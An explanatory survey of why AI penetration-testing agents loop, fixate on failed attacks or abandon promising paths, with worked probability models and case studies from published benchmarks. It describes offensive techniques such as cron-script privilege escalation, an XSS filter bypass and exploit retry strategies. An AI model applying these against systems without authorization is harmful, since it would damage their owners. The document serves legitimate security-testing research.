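# Repetitive loops, fixation and premature switching in AI hacking agents

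## How a hacking agent works and the ways it misjudges when to stop

An AI hacking agent is a language model that runs commands against a computer system. It reads the result of each command and chooses the next, until it breaks in or something else ends the run. Security researchers build such agents to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Almost any system offers several places to attack, and most attempts fail, so the agent must repeatedly decide whether to continue with an attack, vary it, or try something else. It may work for hours on an attack that won't succeed, or abandon one that was a command or two from succeeding.

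### Penetration tests and practice targets

In a penetration test, security specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission, using the tools and techniques of real intruders. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the job into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The testers scan for machines and services, compare what they find with lists of known weaknesses, and try to exploit the likely ones. Breaking into one machine tends to expose others, so the testers then scan again. NIST gives only brief advice on when to drop an attack. If an attack on one vulnerability "proves impossible", the tester should try another.

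The hard part of deciding when to stop is recognising that an attack cannot succeed. In a "black-box" test, the tester sees only what the system shows to outsiders. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) call the resulting uncertainty the core challenge of the work.

Researchers mostly test their agents on capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs. A CTF is a deliberately vulnerable machine or website containing a secret string, the flag, that only a successful attacker can read. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) explains that human testers train on the same exercises and sit certification exams in the same style. Success in a CTF is easy to check. Unlike a real target, a CTF is also guaranteed to have a solution, because someone designed it with one. There is usually only one, and *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*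 (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CTF challenges as solvable by a single attack path.

GOAD, the Game of Active Directory, is a larger practice target. Active Directory is the Microsoft software that manages accounts and permissions across a company's Windows machines, and a domain is a group of machines and accounts under one administration. The *Game of Active Directory* entry in OWASP's public directory of vulnerable software lists five virtual machines in three domains. Each domain has a controlling server, and the other two servers run web and database software. Scripts imitate employees at work because some attacks depend on intercepting other people's traffic. An attacker has to take over one account, use it to reach the next, and work up to an administrator's. According to Deng and colleagues, a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten chained steps, compared with one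 to three for a typical web CTF.

However, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD* documentation describes the network as "extremely vulnerable", with so many flaws that it is too easy to be a proper puzzle.

### One cycle of the agent

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, runs the commands, keeps the memory and enforces the limits. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used a nearly minimal scaffold to run four models 100 times each against a server with a deliberately weak web shop, remote-login service and file-transfer service. At each turn, the model returned brief reasoning, one command, and a label for the phase of the attack. The scaffold ran the command, added the output to the conversation, and sent the conversation back to the model for its next command.

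The storing step is limited by the model's context window, the amount of text that it can process at once. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built agents whose memory was a scratchpad inside the prompt, a growing text of earlier reasoning, commands and outputs. When the scratchpad grew too long, the agent summarised it. Erdem's scaffold for models from commercial providers instead kept the opening instructions and the ten most recent messages, about five exchanges, so an agent on its twelfth command has no record of its second unless a recent reply mentions it. Accuracy can also fall before the window is full. In a test by Deng and colleagues, it fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

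Some scaffolds split the work between models. Happe and Cito used a planner, which kept a written tree of tasks and picked the next one, and an executor, which turned that task into commands. The planner was o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The executor was GPT-4o, a chat model that answers without that stage. Either can misjudge when to stop, because the executor can persist too long in one task and the planner can keep issuing tasks of the same sort.

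Every experiment also sets a budget. Erdem allowed 25 turns and Bouchari and colleagues 50. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, allowed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that providers count to charge for a model's input and output. They limited tokens rather than time because scans and network timeouts make elapsed time an unreliable measure. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, compared an old and a new version of the hacking agent PentestGPT. They capped the new version at 30 to 60 planning decisions, depending on the machine, and at two or four attempts at any one task. Single commands may also have limits. Happe and Cito cut each one off after ten minutes so that a program waiting for input could not stall the run.

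Misjudging when to stop matters because an agent has a limited number of turns. If it has 25 and uses 20 on a login page it can't get past, it has five left for everything else.

### An invented agent with three ways in

Suppose an agent scans a server and finds a staff login page, a file-sharing service and an old web application whose version number matches a published vulnerability. Each is the start of an attack path, a sequence of steps that might lead from the agent's current access to its goal.

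The agent begins with the login page and tries a common password, which the page rejects. The agent submits the same password again, gets the same rejection, and submits it once more. This is a **loop**, in which the agent repeats the same or nearly the same action without new information.

Suppose the agent instead changes the password each time, then the username, then the tool that submits them. No two commands match, but after thirty turns it has learned nothing and has not tried the old application. This is **fixation**, continued work on one path after the evidence favours another. Lovelace and colleagues do not count a change of username, file path, wordlist or command option as a different approach.

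Software can catch a loop fairly easily. Erdem's scaffold told the model to stop repeating itself when three replies in a row began with the same 200 characters, though this check would miss an agent that rewords its reasoning at every turn. Li and colleagues count a command as invalid if the agent is still altering and rerunning an attack after three consecutive failures, whereas Lovelace and colleagues set no number and decide by reading the end of the run. Because the criteria differ, counts of "repetition" from different studies are not interchangeable.

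Next the agent tries the published exploit, a ready-made program for abusing the flaw, on the old application. It gets an error about a missing setting, which suggests that the vulnerable component is there and that the exploit needs adjusting. But the agent moves to the file share and never comes back. This is **premature switching**, which means leaving a path while the evidence still favours it over the alternatives.

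One failed attempt is weaker evidence against a path than it may seem. According to Li and colleagues, the agent may instead have misused a tool, set a wrong parameter, missed a prerequisite, or failed to connect a clue it already had. Happe and Cito add that an attempt can also fail by chance. EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, has a low probability of working even against a vulnerable machine, and it sometimes crashes the machine. How many failures should count against a path depends on how likely the alternatives are to work and how much effort they require.

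At the file share, the agent lists every folder, then catalogues the pages of the old application and rescans the server with different options, but it uses none of this to attack anything. Testers call gathering information about a target enumeration, and it is a normal stage of a test. It becomes **unfocused enumeration** when the agent keeps probing without using what it finds. Bouchari and colleagues call this "scholar-like enumeration". In one of their runs, the agent confirmed at step 9 that it could view other customers' receipts in a shop, then spent six steps guessing at unrelated pages such as an admin panel. It later went back to the receipts and found the flag in one of them at step 22.

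Finally the invented agent reports that the server is secure and ends the run. That is **giving up**.

Suppose, though, that one of the folders on the file share held a staff password. Before the agent opened that folder, the login page was a **dead end**, a path that could not reach the goal from the present state. Afterwards, it was the best path available. A dead end can therefore reopen, which affects what an agent should do with failed paths. **Backtracking**, which means returning to an earlier decision point and taking another path, leaves the login page open for later. **Pruning** removes it from the paths the agent will consider. That saves turns, but if the removal is permanent, the agent will never try the password there. For this reason, the agent that Deng and colleagues built re-examines pruned paths whenever it discovers new credentials.

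### Leaving a path and giving up on a target

An agent that gives up on a challenge has judged that no path will work, including paths it never found. On a CTF this judgement is always mistaken, because a solution exists. Bouchari and colleagues, for example, told their agents to end a run if they judged the challenge unsolvable, but the researchers had themselves solved all 30 challenges by hand. Leaving a single path, such as the login page, is often right, because where one path works, most of the others are dead ends.

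Three of those 30 "solvable" challenges needed a web browser to carry out the attack, and none of the agents had one. An agent that stopped on one of these would have been right that it could not finish with the tools it had, even though it misjudged the target.

The effect of abandoning a workable path also depends on the target's layout. If a CTF has only one path to a solution, an agent that abandons it for good will fail, just as if it had given up. The mistake should matter less on GOAD, where an agent that drops one workable route may well find another.

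Unlike CTF challenges, real systems may have no exploitable vulnerability, as Deng and colleagues point out. An agent that searches such a system properly and then stops has done its job, but a CTF score can't reward that. If developers tuned an agent on CTFs until it never quit, it would presumably use up its whole budget on a well-defended server.

An agent can stop early without giving up, either because it wrongly believes it has succeeded or because its budget runs out mid-attack. Peng and colleagues found that agents in 8 of the 13 open-source systems they tested mistook some other text for the flag and ended the run. One of Erdem's models often declared the attack complete after breaking only one or two of the three services. Lovelace and colleagues exclude from their statistics any run that a limit cut off while it was still making progress.

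### Forgetting and lack of skill

Forgetting is one of two other faults that can produce the same behaviour as bad judgement about when to stop. If the rejected password has dropped out of the scratchpad, the agent may try it again because its text no longer shows the first attempt. Forgetting can also look like premature switching, when an agent never follows up a lead because the lead is no longer in its text. Erdem's runs suggest that the cause is hard to identify. A model that kept its full history took credentials from the file-transfer service and tried them on the remote login in 57% of runs, while two models with trimmed histories never did. Forgetting could explain that difference, but GPT-4o-mini, which by Erdem's description had the same trimming, did it in 49% of runs.

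The other fault is a lack of the knowledge or tools to carry out a correct plan. The invented agent might correctly stay with the old application but fail ten times because it keeps writing the exploit command wrongly. From outside, this looks like fixation. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and separated these capability gaps, where the agent states the right approach but gets the command wrong, from failures of planning and memory. To test the distinction, they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its completion rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Some of the apparent fixation had been due to missing documentation.

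Researchers try to tell these faults apart by reading the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and results, and sometimes this is enough. Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer PentestGPT three times on a long practice machine, and it returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run without getting in. Each return was a task with a different objective and followed newly recorded evidence, so they could rule out forgetting. The planner was dividing its work on the two services into smaller and smaller tasks.

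Other records are harder to classify. In a run of the older version, the agent spent about two thirds of its time re-examining a login service and a recording of network traffic, as though it had never analysed them. Lovelace and colleagues scored that run for both forgetting and fixation. Li and colleagues also allow one run to be assigned several causes. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes agents that had already gained control of a machine but believed the attack had failed, and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run. A reader who saw only the commands would probably call that premature switching.

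Lovelace and colleagues concede that it takes judgement to decide whether two actions belong to the same approach, and they keep the relevant passages so that others can check. Hindsight can also distort the assessment, because fixation and premature switching are errors relative to the evidence the agent had at the time, while someone reviewing the run afterwards usually knows which path works. Li and colleagues define premature abandonment as leaving a "viable" path, but an agent can have good reason to leave a viable path if everything it has seen so far points elsewhere.

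## When leaving an attack path is the right decision

A reviewer needs a standard that uses only what the agent could have known at the time, to avoid judging by hindsight. Mathematicians developed one in probability theory for searching for lost objects and choosing between slot machines, and some have since applied it to computer attacks.

### What a failed attempt does to the estimate

Suppose that before its first try at attacking the old web application, the invented agent estimates a probability $p$ that the attack path is viable. Each try succeeds with probability $q$ if the path is viable and always fails if it is a dead end.

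A run of $n$ failures can then arise in two ways. Either the path is viable and the agent was unlucky $n$ times, which has probability $p(1-q)^n$, or the path was a dead end all along, which has probability $1-p$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of the unlucky run by the sum of the two:

$$P(\text{viable after } n \text{ failures}) = \frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

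Multiplying the result by $q$ gives the chance that the next try works. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, the estimates fall as follows.

| Failures so far | Chance that the path is viable | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.079 |

Suppose the file share is an untried, independent path with $p = 0.3$ and the same $q$ and effort per try. The first try there has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of working. After three failures on the web application, another try there still has a higher chance, 0.102. After a fourth failure that chance falls to 0.079, and the agent should switch to the file share.

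If the first try on the file share fails, the agent should return to the web application, because the next try on the file share has a 0.069 chance of success, compared with 0.079 for the web application. From then on, it should alternate between the two.

If the agent has ten tries, this rule gives seven to the application and three to the file share, and the agent succeeds 64% of the time. Spending all ten on the application succeeds 58% of the time. Dropping the application after one failure and spending the other nine tries on the file share succeeds only 42% of the time. With these numbers, premature switching lowers the success rate far more than fixation does, mainly because the application starts out twice as likely to be viable.

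Deciding when to give up is a problem in optimal stopping, the study of when to end a process that uses resources as it continues. If success is worth the effort of 20 tries, a try with less than a 5% chance of success isn't worth making. The agent should then quit after nine failures, six on the application and three on the file share. In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Hoffmann (2015) gives his simulated attacker the option to give up. He acknowledges that the penalty for giving up is hard to set, and suggests instead giving the attacker a fixed budget and maximising its chance of reaching the goal.

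### Boxes, slot machines and several barriers in a row

In an older version of the problem, an object is hidden in one of several boxes, and a searcher who opens the right box may still overlook it. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) explains that the fastest search on average always opens the box with the highest chance of success per unit of time. By this rule, if each try on the file share took three times as long, the agent should stay with the web application until the eighth failure.

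When an object is hidden in exactly one of several boxes, a failed search of one box makes each of the others more likely to hold it. A CTF with a single solution works the same way, unlike a network whose attack paths are independent. Suppose exactly one path is viable, with a 60% chance that it is the application, 30% that it is the file share and 10% that it is something else. After two failures on the application, the file share is slightly more likely, at 43% against 42%. The agent should therefore leave after two failures, whereas it should wait for four if the paths were independent. An agent tuned on single-solution CTFs could learn to leave too early on a network with several ways in.

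The other classic version is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose player repeatedly chooses which arm to pull. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) treats attack paths as the arms. In its simplest example, one path has a 0.8 chance of success on the first try and 0.6 on the second, and the other has a 0.7 chance. The attacker should try the first path once and, if that fails, switch to the other. The paper proves that when each path has a single barrier and the chances fall with every failure, always making the most promising next attempt is optimal. When the chances rise with every failure, the attacker should choose one path and never leave it.

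With a short list of candidate passwords, the chance that the next guess works can rise after each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the right password is on a list of ten, and each candidate is equally likely. The first guess has a 6% chance of working. After nine wrong guesses, the chance that the password is on the list has dropped to 13%, but only one candidate is left, so the tenth guess has that same 13% chance. An agent most of the way down such a list should usually finish it, unless the account is about to lock.

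Comparing just the next try on each path stops working when a path has several barriers in a row, because breaking only the first may gain the attacker nothing. Ling and colleagues show that a greedy attacker, who always takes the best next try, can do arbitrarily badly, and so can one who never switches paths. In one set of their simulations, with five paths of three barriers each, attackers scored from 0 for failure to 1 for instant success. The greedy attacker averaged 0.15 and the best possible attacker 0.51 against the same defences, though the gap is wider because the researchers had tuned those defences against the greedy attacker.

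Deciding when to leave an attack path involves a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation here means taking the option that looks best now, not exploiting software. Exploration means trying an option partly for what it may reveal or open up. The Gittins index, a standard tool for bandit problems, combines both in one score per option. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) interpret the index as how good the alternative must be before the attacker would rather abandon the path.

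In one of their examples, a slow attack is certain to work in 2.5 units of time. Another, the entry attack, takes one unit and achieves nothing by itself, but it opens 20 quick attacks that each have a one in ten chance of working. The best attacker starts with the entry attack and scores 0.18. An attacker who treated each quick attack as needing its own entry attack would choose the slow attack and score 0.08.

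Scanning a target is also a form of exploration. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that assigns probabilities to its beliefs about the target and keeps observing only while another observation has a higher expected value than an attack. By that test, enumeration becomes unfocused once no likely result would change the agent's next action.

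All these rules require numbers that a real agent doesn't have. Ling and colleagues describe estimating them as arguably among the hardest tasks in modelling cybersecurity. The agent that Deng and colleagues built uses a rough substitute, a Task Difficulty Index that guides a tree search. The right time to switch depends heavily on these estimates. If $q$ were 0.1 on both paths instead of 0.3, an agent should leave the web application after the twelfth failure, not the fourth. A less skilled agent therefore has more reason to persist than a skilled one, because its failures are weaker evidence about the target.

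### When repeating the same attack makes sense

The formula treats every try as independent. But an exploit normally works only if the target has the right configuration, so running an identical command again on an unchanged target gives the same result. Hoffmann therefore proposes an "apply-once constraint", which allows each exploit only once per machine. Without it, a simulated attacker can rerun a hopeless exploit until its modelled chance of success is practically 100%. The same applies to large numbers of attackers. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a defence which stops a technique once will typically stop every copy of it.

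An agent stuck in a loop learns almost nothing about the attack path from repeating the same failed attempt, so ten identical failures should count as roughly one. If it then abandons the path because ten attempts have failed, it makes a second mistake by treating the repeats as separate evidence.

Some attacks do depend on chance. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) disclosed a flaw in widely used remote-login software, a race condition that an attacker can exploit only by hitting a very brief window of time. The technology news site The Stack put the effort at about 10,000 attempts over six hours to a week. At those odds, a thousand failures in a row should lower a 60% estimate only to about 58%.

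A scaffold's time limit can make an attack that needs many tries look hopeless, even when the server is vulnerable. Splunk's *regreSSHion* gives a rate of 100 connections every two minutes. With a ten-minute limit on each command, like the one Happe and Cito set, an agent would get about 500 tries per command and have roughly a 5% chance of success.

Repeating an attack takes time, and it can also crash the target or alert the defenders. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) gives the example of an exploit that succeeds half the time, does nothing 49% of the time and crashes the machine 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, an attacker who repeats it until something happens will get in about 98% of the time and crash the target about 2% of the time. In Lohn's model, every attempt carries some chance of detection. If that chance is 5%, an attacker who needs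 20 attempts goes unnoticed only 36% of the time.

### Hidden faults, near-misses and new credentials

Attempts that look different can fail for the same reason. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard neither. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) calculated how strongly this silence suggested that the wreck was elsewhere. A ship passing close enough had a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if each survived or broke independently, but a 72% chance if the crash would have either spared both or destroyed both. Both beacons had apparently failed, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that searchers who had ruled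 out that area would not have found the wreck.

A hacking agent can try ten variations of an exploit that all contain the same wrong setting. Stone and colleagues allowed for this kind of hidden fault by assuming a 70% chance that an early surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Suppose the agent allows a 20% chance of a hidden fault in its attack on the web application. After four failures, the path is then 37% likely to be viable, up from 26% without that allowance, but another try with the same setup has only a 5% chance of working. If the agent first finds and fixes any fault, the next try has an 11% chance, which beats the 9% at the file share. The agent should therefore do a quick check of its setup before switching.

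A failure can also raise the estimated chance that a path is viable. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of professional testers, reports that testers often can't tell whether an error points to a vulnerability, and that they use a tool's output to refine its next use. The invented agent got an error about a missing setting from the old application. If, among failed tries, this error is three times as common on viable paths as on dead ends, seeing it on the fourth failure raises the chance that the path is viable from 26% to 52%, and the agent should stay.

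Hoffmann notes that an exploit's success or failure gives information about other exploits that rely on similar configurations. If a failure suggests that the server is up to date, the agent should lower its estimated chance of success for every attack that needs an outdated server, including attacks it has not tried.

New access can change the estimate for a path that the agent has already left. In a run that Tan and colleagues trace, the attacker fails twice at one barrier, then breaks another, which exposes two more. It fails once at each of those, returns to the original barrier, fails again and is locked out, then succeeds elsewhere. Their model removes an option for good only when a lockout makes it impossible or when it can no longer help the attacker reach the target. On a real network, new credentials can reopen even a path that seemed impossible, like the invented agent's staff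 login page. The agent then needs a new estimate, because its failed guesses there are little evidence that a real password would fail.

### Judging the choice apart from the result

An agent that follows the switching rule perfectly in the worked example still fails in 36% of its ten-try runs. When it correctly leaves the web application after four failures, the application is viable 26% of the time, and someone who knew the solution might mark every departure in those cases as premature. An agent that wrongly stays for a fifth try succeeds on that try 8% of the time, which makes the decision to stay look correct.

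People are prone to judging a decision by its outcome even when they have the relevant facts. In five studies from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty. They rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

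Success rates over many runs are better evidence than a single result because luck averages out, but the differences can be small. Researchers would need about 1,200 runs of each strategy to distinguish the best rule's 64% success rate from the 58% rate of never switching, at the usual statistical standards. Erdem ran each model 100 times. A reviewer with only a few transcripts has to work out what the agent had seen before each decision and compare the options it had at the time.

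## Transcripts of agents that kept repeating a failed attack

Researchers noticed fixation in some of the first AI hacking agents. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. The agent started with an ordinary user account and had to gain access to root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. It routinely succeeded, but its commands and the weaknesses it found varied across tens of runs of the same script. Happe and Cito thought this happened because the model focused too much on single aspects of the machine.

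In the retrospective *How We Got Here?* (netidee, 2026), Happe writes that the prototype fixated on one approach "long after most human pen-testers would have moved on". He had more than ten years of testing experience to compare it with, but he gives no count. Human testers also get stuck this way, but less often as they gain experience.

### Working through one service at a time

*PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the chat models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines. A human expert ran the commands that the model proposed and returned the output without advice, so the model chose which path to follow. GPT-4 broke into five machines, Bard into two and GPT-3.5 into one.

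The models searched depth-first, concentrating on the most recent problem and seldom turning to a new target until they had exhausted the current one. Experienced testers instead looked across everything they had found and chose the most promising move. Deng and colleagues measured this tendency in their 2026 paper. The original PentestGPT, the agent from the 2023 study, went an average of 12.4 steps down a path before changing course and explored 3.2 branches per machine. A redesigned version changed course after 5.1 steps and explored 7.8 branches.

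The 2023 study also tabulated causes of failure across 195 trials:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrote a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlocked operations | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not write a valid exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

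The totals add up to 285 across 195 trials, so some trials had more than one cause. Deadlock affected at most 45 trials, or 23%. Deng and colleagues also use "deadlock" for the point at which a run ends without a solution, so the 45 cases could include loops, fixation and agents that had run out of ideas.

The study also counted steps the models proposed that were not in the standard solution. The most common was brute-force password guessing, which the models proposed 235 times, followed by trying published exploits, at 81. GPT-4 had the fewest deadlocks but proposed password guessing most often, 92 times. This count depends on hindsight, because a tester who doesn't have the solution can reasonably try a few passwords before moving on.

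### Adjusting an attack that does not fit the target

In *AutoPT*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe fixation at the level of single requests. They built agents on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and had them try to exploit 20 published vulnerabilities in web software. An agent scanned the site, looked up published exploits and tried one.

In one example, the agent tries an exploit unrelated to the target. The server returns a 404 error, which means it found nothing at that address. The agent changes the encoding of the request and sends it again. It then keeps rearranging the parameters and adjusting other details without trying the other exploits it found.

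A 404 is fairly strong evidence that the software this exploit needs isn't there. The agent could reasonably check the address once, but rearranging the parameters won't help if the page doesn't exist. According to Wu and colleagues, even junior testers move to another exploit after one or two failures.

They present the example as typical but don't say which model produced it or how many runs it occurred in. Their table of failure causes has no row for loops or fixation. For GPT-4o in the simpler of their two scaffolds, the most common cause was giving up early, in 65 of 86 failed runs. The agent in the 404 example persisted far too long, but agents in the same experiment often ended the whole attempt after a few failed exploits.

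Wu and colleagues also describe an agent repairing a command that it no longer needed. It had already scanned the target with one tool and tried some of the results without success. It then tried to run a second scan with Nmap, a common network scanner, but wrote an incomplete command. The agent kept trying to get Nmap to work and never went back to the remaining results from the first scan.

Repairing a broken command is often right, since the agent learns nothing about the target from an attack that never ran. But here the agent mistakenly spent turns on a scan when it already had results to follow up. In another run, GPT-4o treated a failed exploit as a possible network problem and checked the target's address, which was already in its instructions.

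Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025), in *LLMs as Hackers*, found that all the models they tested (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3) repeated attempts with smaller variations. Each agent had up to 60 rounds to become root on each of 12 Linux machines, each with a single weakness. The models retried the same passwords and repeated file searches with the options in a different order or the same permission written another way. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept trying to run commands as an administrator, although every refusal message showed that its account had no right to do so.

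One of their GPT-4-Turbo runs failed because the agent gave up on the right approach too early and then fixated on a wrong one. The agent altered a script that the machine ran as root every minute, so that the script would create a way to become root. It tried to use this in rounds 22 to 25, but the machine had not yet run the altered script. It then spent rounds 26 to 60 examining other scheduled scripts and never tried again, although the same attempt would probably have worked by then.

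### Nine proposals of the same command

The clearest case of exact repetition is in *PenTest2.0* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o mini an ordinary account on a vulnerable Linux machine, ten turns to become root, and an instruction not to suggest exactly the same faulty command twice. The agent used all ten turns in three of the seven scaffold versions they tested. One of those three versions kept a list of tasks and their status. In its log from June 2025, the model proposes the same command at every turn from 2 through 10.

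Al-Sinani and Mitchell checked by hand and found that the attack had worked on turn 1, when the agent gained root. Its command had opened an interactive session, which the scaffold could not read, so the scaffold reported a connection error. The agents in *Staying on the Attack Path* that took a detour after gaining control of a machine had also failed to notice their success, but the cause there was the model's faulty output and hallucinations.

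Al-Sinani and Mitchell conclude that the model ignored its instructions. They report that, in the version with no optional features, it repeated commands that were visible in its history. The log from the task-list version allows another explanation. The command in turn 1 opened one kind of shell (the program that accepts typed commands), and the command the model proposed from turn 2 onwards would have opened a different kind. The scaffold skipped the second command as a duplicate, and the summary of attempted commands lists only the first.

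At turn 10, the model's own history also listed only the first command, and the model wrote that it was trying a different shell to get around the error. The prompt stayed at 2,632 tokens from turn 2 to turn 10, so the model probably received much the same text nine times and may have treated the repeated command as new each time.

A third version of the agent, which could look up attack techniques, tried four different programs for opening a root shell in its first four turns. It proposed a fifth at turn 5, then went back to the second program and proposed it at every turn from 6 to 10.

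The other four versions, which used a hint from a human, an instruction to reason step by step, or both, finished in one or two turns. The hint told the model to run a command that prints the account's identity instead of opening a shell, and the scaffold could read that output. The step-by-step versions also supplied worked examples from earlier successful attacks. These changes ended the loop by making success visible, so the result is little evidence that they would help an agent abandon an attack that cannot work. The experiment also used only one machine, which every version could break into.

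*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, measures this kind of repetition as the share of commands whose normalised form has appeared before. Normalising can catch repeated commands that differ only superficially, but it would probably miss much of the repetition in the 404 example, where the agent kept changing the request but never changed the exploit.

### Why agents might repeat themselves

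One explanation is that the model pays too much attention to recent text. Deng and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues both cite earlier research in which language models attended mostly to the beginning and end of a prompt. In a long hacking run, the latest failure is at the end and older leads are in the middle. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated failures within one task keep the model's attention on that task, but they offer this as an intuition. None of them tested the idea by moving the latest failure elsewhere in the prompt and rerunning the agent. The explanation also doesn't fit PenTest2.0 well, because a prompt of 2,632 tokens is short enough that the model is unlikely to overlook the middle.

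Another possibility is that error messages lead a model to try fixing the failed command without checking whether it is still worth running. The 404 and Nmap examples fit this explanation, and the instructions in PenTest2.0 required the model to retry a corrected version of any command that failed because of a syntax error.

But Happe and colleagues often saw the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded a useful script, failed to run it because the machine called the program "python3" instead of "python", and did not correct the name. The models also often added an instruction to their commands that discarded error messages, so they never saw some of the errors. Nobody in these studies removed or reworded the errors to see whether the agent would stop making repairs, so this cause too is only inferred.

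Researchers have tested only one proposed cause, the lack of a record of rejected ideas, and only indirectly. Happe and colleagues replaced the log of past commands with a summary that the model rewrote after each command. With the summary, GPT-4-Turbo broke into eight of the 12 machines instead of four. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed at two, and the larger Llama 3 model fell from three to one. GPT-4-Turbo's summaries also listed attacks to try next, so better planning may explain the gain. Happe and colleagues counted successful break-ins, not how often the models repeated themselves.

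Lovelace and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2026. They added a running list of findings and dead ends to the older version of PentestGPT and showed it to the model before each new piece of output. The list did not improve the results and nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle. In the stalled runs they could review, the agent already had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific plan of attack.

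This suggests that remembering dead ends is not enough, but writing the list also changed how much work the model did in each cycle, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of memory. Lovelace and colleagues gave the newer version a similar memory, but its agents never lost track of earlier findings in the way the memory was meant to prevent. Those agents also solved all three practice machines in the main test, which left little to improve.

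### Repetition in newer models

Most of these transcripts come from models that are now old. In the 2026 comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, the older PentestGPT, running on the openly available Kimi K2.5, never finished two of the three practice machines, although it completed about half of the steps on them. The newer version, running on Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three. The improvement can't be credited to the model alone, because the scaffold and its memory changed too. Solutions to all three machines are also public, and the models may have seen them in training.

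On the fourth, longer machine, the newer version, running Claude Opus 5, kept returning to the same two services. PentestGPT's maintainers had seen much the same in their own run on that machine. The planner kept choosing more discovery and enumeration tasks and never chose an exploitation task.

Four runs on a single machine, including the maintainers' one, cannot show how common this problem is, but they do show that it still occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5. Claude Opus 5's repetition is also harder to detect than GPT-4o mini's nine identical proposals, because each of Claude's tasks looked reasonable when read separately.

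## Transcripts of agents that left a promising path too soon

An agent that drops a good path too early is harder to spot than one stuck in a loop, because it usually moves on to something that looks like useful work. Bouchari and colleagues published two such runs as examples of how their simplest design, a single agent working alone, loses focus. They took their 30 web challenges from the 104 that the security company XBOW released in November 2024. Waisman (2024) offered the full set in *XBOW validation benchmarks* as a way to check vendors' claims. The sample of 30 covers 14 kinds of vulnerability, with 10 easy challenges, 16 medium and 4 hard.

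### A short detour and an abandoned bypass

In the first run, in the online shop, the agent found that it could read other customers' receipts but made six unrelated probes before going back to them. Two of those probes guessed addresses where a flag might be. The flag was in the receipt for order 300401.

This is a mild case, since the detour used only six of the agent's 50 steps and did not stop it from winning. Each probe took one request, and CTF designers do sometimes leave things at obvious addresses. But the agent had just confirmed a real flaw, and it could have tested a long range of order numbers in a single step with a Python script.

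The second run failed. The challenge involved cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website displays an attacker's input and a visitor's browser runs it as code. The site's filter blocked input containing HTML tags, which such attacks usually rely on. Between steps 26 and 31 the agent worked out what the filter blocked and found that a tag with a space before its name got through.

The agent never used this bypass. By step 36 it was searching the site's images for text that looked like a flag. At step 38 it found the letters "nCTF" in one image and investigated them, although short runs of letters occur in image files by chance. It then searched more images and guessed addresses for a stylesheet. It was still searching images at step 50, when its budget ran out.

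### Whether the bypass led anywhere

According to Bouchari and colleagues, the second agent could not have finished the attack even if it had stayed on this path. All their agents failed all three cross-site scripting challenges, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a browser to display the page and run the injected code.

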